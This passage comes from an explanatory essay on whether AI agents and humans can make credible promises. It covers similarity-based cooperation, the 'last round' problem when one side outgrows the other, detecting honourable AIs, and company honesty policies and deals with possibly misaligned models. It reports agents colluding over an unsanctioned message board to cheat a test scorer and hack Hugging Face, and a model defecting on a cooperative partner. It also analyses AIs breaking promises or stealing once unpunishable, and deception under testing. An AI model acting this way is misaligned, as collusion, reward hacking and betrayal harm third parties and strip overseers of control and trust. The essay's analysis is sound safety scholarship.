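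The researchers then let models play with similarity scores based on real comparisons. When the scores came from agreement on moral questions, the models averaged 1.73 points, almost as much as with repetition in CoopEval and well above its results for reputation. When the scores came from very difficult exam questions, on which their answers differed widely, the models averaged only 1.02. The average rose to 1.62 when models read one another's answers to the same exam questions, with explanations, and judged the similarity themselves, though they overestimated how similar their answers were. If both partners make this mistake, both may benefit, but GPT-5.4 mini would defect and collect 3 points from a partner that cooperated.

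Cooperation based on similarity also became much harder with more than two players. Unlike promising, it works only between agents that are alike, or believe they are, so it offers little to a human dealing with a machine or to two agents with very different designs.

Agents that resemble one another may also cooperate against everyone else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a case from July 2026 with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all supposedly working in separate, closed environments. Within four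 hours they found a way to cheat on the test they were taking, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

The case shows that LLM agents can cooperate on a large scale without being asked, but it is weaker evidence that they did so because they were similar. An agent may lose nothing by sharing a trick that helps everyone, in which case there is no social dilemma. Similarity, or loyalty to the group, would explain more if agents gave up some of their own success to help the others. Either way, their cooperation harmed Hugging Face, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users and third parties in the same way.

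## Whether agreements hold once one side no longer needs the other

Gossip, deposits and liable owners deter an agent from cheating because it would lose something later. They do not deter an agent that has grown too strong for anyone to shun, fine or sue. Suppose two trading firms have kept their agreements for years, and then one buys every port the other uses. The larger firm could now take a shipment and refuse to pay. The smaller firm cannot retaliate, and the larger one no longer needs partners who might hear of the theft. If the larger firm also controls the courts, the smaller one cannot enforce a contract against it.

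The smaller firm will get its money only if the larger firm's managers are disposed to pay. On the view that incentives matter most, they won't pay. If a disposition to keep promises is enough, as others hold, managers who have it will pay because they agreed to. Those who think cooperation needs several motives can add that sympathy or a sense of fairness might also lead the managers to pay, since neither depends on how strong the smaller firm is. But fear of retaliation or a bad reputation no longer gives them a reason to pay.

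### The last round

When two selfish players know that the tenth round of a prisoner's dilemma is their last, cooperation unravels from that round back to the first. This depends on each player being certain that the other is selfish.

Suppose instead that you are selfish but think there is a chance *k* that your partner is a promise-keeper, who has agreed to cooperate in every round and will do so until you defect. You will defect in the tenth round regardless. If you have cooperated until then, you will get 3 from a promise-keeper and 1 from a selfish partner, or 1 + 2*k* on average. If you defect in the ninth round, you gain one point immediately but get only 1 in the tenth. Cooperating in the ninth round is therefore worthwhile when *k* is at least 1/2. If half or more of the players are promise-keepers, even two selfish players can cooperate for nine rounds, because each hopes to cheat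 a promise-keeper in the tenth.

Promise-keepers can support cooperation among people who aren't disposed to keep promises, but only until the last round. In that round, a promise-keeper still gets a payoff of 0 from a selfish partner.

Outside games with a fixed number of rounds, nobody announces the last round. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that it can still be obvious, as when one party becomes powerful enough to betray the other with no realistic chance of retaliation. Both players can cheat at the end of a ten-round game, but after such a shift in power only the stronger side can. A weaker side that sees this coming has a reason to stop cooperating earlier, perhaps by refusing to help its partner grow stronger.

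*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the point at which the stronger side no longer needs to cooperate. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can do nothing or punish it at some loss to themselves. Their threat to punish is credible only if they would lose less by punishing than by letting the theft go. Suppose they would lose 5 by letting it go and 3 by punishing it. They would punish, so the AI is better off buying. If the AI grows strong enough that they would lose 8 by punishing it, the threat is no longer credible and the AI steals, even though its goals haven't changed.

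### Why a promise from a young AI may be worthless

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that people could still shut down but that might grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI promises people a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the promise, because it probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake and nobody could punish it once it had grown.

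Yudkowsky and Soares test this conclusion on a case where both sides badly want a deal. A laboratory has built one AI, and a reckless rival is two months from building another that would wipe out humanity and destroy the first AI. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the first AI can bind itself to a promise. The laboratory still cannot tell whether the AI has done so. The AI might be lying, or it might sincerely believe in a commitment that it will later think foolish.

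They compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. Only he knows whether the car works. If 90 per cent of salesmen sell working cars, the car is worth $9,000 to you on average and you should buy it. If only 70 per cent do, it is worth $7,000 and you should walk away, even if this salesman happens to be honest.

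A car buyer who knows little about cars is worse off if salesmen can tell who understands them, because they will sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might similarly keep its deals with agents that can read its mind but not with humans, just as FairBot cooperates only with programs it can prove will cooperate with it. The superintelligence could reason that people would have released any AI that agreed to the deal, so its willingness to keep the promise had gained it nothing. To give it a reason to keep its word, people would have to recognise and refuse to release any AI that would later break the deal.

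The AI could offer to help them check, but they couldn't tell whether the tools it gave them for reading its mind worked. An AI clever enough to design strong safeguards could also make them easy to bypass.

This is a strong argument about an AI that keeps promises only when it benefits from doing so. It does not apply to an AI that would keep its word anyway, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training is unlikely to produce one. A desperate laboratory might reply that a small chance of an honest partner is better than certain death from the rival's AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a buyer doesn't make a car work by convincing himself that he has no other option. That is true, but someone stranded in a desert might still sensibly buy a car that probably won't start.

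### Treaties and conquests

As historical evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares cite treaties that some Native Americans made with European colonists. The colonists broke some of these treaties and drove tribes off the land once the tribes could no longer resist. Concern for their reputation did not stop the colonists, perhaps because other powers already did not fully trust them. They may also have cared little about betraying foreigners who could no longer threaten them.

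Their other example comes from eighteenth-century India, where the British East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become its nawab, or ruler. Soon afterwards the Company effectively ruled Bengal. This is a clearer case of a dangerous ally than of a broken promise, because the Company could have made him nawab and still taken power for itself without breaking the terms of the agreement.

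Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that some European factions mostly kept their deals with Native Americans, and that some of those tribes survive today. They say many rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters, but name none. Their examples therefore show that the stronger side sometimes breaks its word, but not how often it does so or why some deals lasted. A ruler who rewarded his backers may have been honourable, or he may have wanted other backers later.

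Experiments recreate the last round under more controlled conditions, but with far smaller stakes. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the first player could not punish the second, yet most second players who promised to roll the die did so, even though it cost them $4 on average. People can therefore keep a promise when nothing forces them to, but their willingness to give up $4 is weak evidence of whether a government would keep a promise with a province at stake.

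A treaty also has to bind people who did not sign it, so an official who breaks one may never have promised anything himself. An AI that changes greatly after making a promise raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should think of the weaker AI and its more capable successor as different people, and they note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

### Whether honour lasts as a mind grows

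Kaarel's plan in *Honorable AI* needs an AI that keeps its promise even after it becomes too powerful to punish. In the comments on the essay, TsviBT suggests that human honesty may be natural only for minds with very limited abilities. A more capable mind could gain more by being honest only with those who can tell whether it is lying.

In reply, Kaarel distinguishes two changes that greater intelligence might bring. An AI might stop being honourable in new dealings with beings that can't read it, or it might break promises it has already made. The plan fails only in the second case, which he thinks is less likely. TsviBT thinks the second case is quite likely, because a wiser agent should probably go back on some of its commitments.

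Kaarel also gives a reason for an agent to be honest with others who can't predict it. The agent would like them to bring it offers, so it would like to announce that it will treat them honourably. If the announcement were false, the agent would have to mislead its own kind about its intentions, which would make it harder for them to think and plan together, so the simplest solution is to actually intend to treat the others honourably. TsviBT objects that similar agents could sincerely praise honour among themselves without being ready to keep a promise to aliens. Europeans who kept their word to one another but not to Native Americans would fit that description.

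Another commenter estimates that between one in a thousand and one in ten million creatures are honourable, a much higher share than Kaarel's one in ten billion, because many species may have evolved to read one another better than humans can. The higher estimate helps Kaarel's case, but the reason for it makes TsviBT's objection harder to answer. If creatures become honourable because others can read them, they have less reason to be honourable to humans, who can't read them.

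An agent that values keeping its word has a reason to protect that trait, so it should refuse any change to its own mind that it expects would make it break a promise. But it may fail to foresee a change's effect. Suppose each major change has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the trait unnoticed. After 100 changes, the chance that the trait survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per change, the chance that it survives is about 90 per cent.

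Kaarel thinks a random person offered many quick ways to improve themselves would probably do it badly, and might come to regard friends and family roughly as they now regard ants. But he considers improving oneself much safer than building a new mind. An AI could test each change on a copy first, and it would have plenty of time to be careful. It might not need to change much either. Kaarel finds it plausible that a very able human who ran 100 times faster and could copy himself would get AI development banned in about a year. The promise could also forbid the AI to improve itself further until the job was done.

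TsviBT asks Kaarel about a version of the problem of Bill and the caps. In this version, the AI has promised a solar system to a being that cares only about making paperclips. It later realises that it could take the solar system back without losing anything else, and that every reasonable agent would approve. TsviBT asks whether it would still keep its word. Kaarel replies that an agent can commit to something more deeply than by calculation, as people do when they take over a family business and come to care about it. TsviBT finds this kind of commitment beautiful but thinks it is a human trait, which might also appear in other social species, and has little to do with bargains between unfriendly strangers.

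Kaarel also suggests that the AI might not see its position as a last round. It may want to live among others again and be honest with them about its past, or hope that a record of honour will get it chosen for another great task. Someone might even keep such a promise for fear of divine punishment. These reasons of reputation and incentive would help the plan, but an AI that needed them would not show that a disposition is enough.

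### Whether anyone could detect honour in advance

Even if honour can last, the makers still have to find an AI that has it. Kaarel imagines producing many candidates and rejecting any that fail a set of tests. This works only if fewer dishonourable candidates than honourable ones pass. A test might pass every honourable candidate and wrongly pass one in a million dishonourable ones. If one candidate in ten billion is honourable, about 10,000 dishonourable AIs will pass for each honourable one. If one in a thousand is honourable, about a thousand honourable AIs will pass for each dishonourable one. The accuracy the test needs therefore depends largely on how rare honour is, which is disputed.

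The makers could also lose the benefit of a good test by bargaining badly. Kaarel considers asking several AIs that have passed the test to bid for the deal, so that humans keep more of the universe. But an AI that doesn't intend to keep its promises can offer anything, so the best offer would tend to come from a dishonest AI that the test had failed to catch.

Kaarel thinks the tests become far less reliable if the AIs suspect that someone is looking for honest ones, because they then all have a reason to appear honest. He would rather find a diary entry or a chat with a friend in which an AI resolved to be honest while having no idea that outsiders were watching. He admits it would be difficult to keep a capable AI that unaware. It would be even harder with an LLM, which may have read discussions of these tests.

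Researchers have begun to work on a simpler problem, whether a model says what it believes. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied settings where models generate statements the models believe to be false. The best techniques included further training on general examples that discourage deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. If such methods became reliable, an AI could no longer win its release with a promise it already meant to break. But the methods would not expose an AI that sincerely meant to keep its promise and was wrong about what it would later become. Yudkowsky and Soares think ruling this out would require working out how the future superintelligence would make decisions, which seems to them much harder than checking what the present AI believes.

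### When people make the promise

With today's AI systems, people are the stronger side. A company can test a model, retrain it or stop using it, and the model can do little in return. *Against Coercion* (2026) asks readers to imagine waking up as an intelligent system whose designers say they will destroy it unless it adopts their values. Its author would respond with anger, fear and disappointment, but above all with mistrust, and asks why we should expect an artificial agent to respond differently.

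A company might want an AI model to trust it even if the model is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the company's. If the model is too weak to have a good chance of seizing power, the company could offer it money or computing time in return for evidence of its misalignment or help with safety research. Once the model has provided this, though, the company has what it wanted and could withhold the reward.

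Yudkowsky and Soares oppose deals that depend on an AI keeping its word after it becomes a superintelligence, but they think people should keep any promise they make to an AI. They report that in 2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and that some users had no qualms about promising this without intending to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is wrong, even though they doubt ChatGPT is sentient.

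A model has good reason to distrust an offer from its developer, which controls most of what the model sees and remembers and routinely tests it in made-up situations. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI unsure whether it will receive what it was promised will need more generous terms. If 99 of every 100 offers are tests, and the model cannot tell which one is real, an offer has to be worth 100 times what the model gives up. With only four tests for each real offer, five times would be enough.

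### Three ways to make a human promise believable

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, makes three proposals in *Being honest with AIs*. The first is that companies stop testing models with fake deals, which would make real offers a larger share of the offers a model sees. Companies could still deceive models in most other experiments, including tests of whether a model would seize power if it could. The only lies they would give up are those about situations in which they might one day need a model's trust, such as an offer to pay for evidence of misalignment.

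His second proposal is that a company choose a particular string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. The string would not need to be secret, because the company would remove it from whatever ordinary users typed so that they could not use it to gain a model's trust. Models would learn what the string meant during training.

The third is compensation. If a model harmed its own interests to help people, the company would later try to make up for the loss, especially if the company had deceived the model. The model could then act as if an offer were honest even when it might not be. Finnveden hopes that much more capable AIs will eventually be able to work out what happened and what each model is owed. To allow this, companies would have to keep copies of their models and, ideally, the prompts those models received.

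He recommends making these commitments in public. Breaking them would embarrass a company, and people would discuss the commitments online. Later models would read those discussions in their training data and might judge them too extensive and natural for the company to have invented. The company would then have a reason to keep its commitments even to a model it no longer needed, because the next model could learn how it had treated the last one.

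Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the proposals into rules a company could adopt. It replaces the single string with a pair of tags around each statement the company vouches for. Only designated staff could use the tags. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report. Staff who reported violations would be protected from retaliation. The company would also try to include its internal records about the tags in the training data, and would not remove records of its own violations.

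The policy has two exceptions. The text a model first learns from may contain false statements between the tags, since people online may discuss the tags and say untrue things. The company may also lie between the tags when it has to test how a model responds to every possible input, but it must first train that model not to trust them. On compensation, the draft contains only a statement of intent and a rule about saving data, because the details have not been worked out. The whole document is described as a rough research note.

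### What could defeat these policies

The tags help only if the model believes the policy is real. A model can't easily check a cryptographic proof without outside software, and the company might control that software too. The company could also fake the public discussion, though this would take far more work than faking one message. The model has the used-car buyer's difficulties with the sides reversed, except that here the company, the stronger party, wants the model to be able to check.

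Other people could also undermine a company's credibility. A customer who can retrain a model might remove what it had learned about the tags. Researchers can sometimes give a model a belief by directly altering its internal workings, without showing it a statement it could question. Forethought does not settle what the rules for this should be.

A company may be unable to keep even a sincere promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people today have no authority to commit the resources of the far future, and a reader's comment adds that a technology company can't negotiate for its government or for humanity. Finnveden accepts that compensation would be limited. No company could give an AI 80 per cent of all future resources in return for giving up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world. He doubts that any deal would do much to stop an AI with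 such a good chance of success. An AI that cared only about the next year would gain nothing from a promise to investigate later.

According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib proposes giving AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts, as corporations do, whether or not they are conscious. A model could then rely on a court to enforce its agreements instead of relying on its maker's honesty. This is the incentive view's solution, and it works only while the courts are stronger than both parties. Salib also warns that a model that admits to being misaligned may receive its payment and still lose out, because its makers can retrain it or decline to release it.

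The results of one early deal are hard to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and that the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish. Claude may not have wanted the money, or may not have expected anyone to pay it. Redwood Research's Finnveden praises the researchers for keeping their main promises, but notes that the original prompt misdescribed Anthropic's training.

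*A taxonomy of barriers* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. If a model points out a flaw and its makers can confirm it the same day, they can pay the model that day, so it doesn't have to trust them for years. This approach excludes the largest bargains, such as a promise not to seize power later, because nobody can quickly confirm that an AI has kept it.
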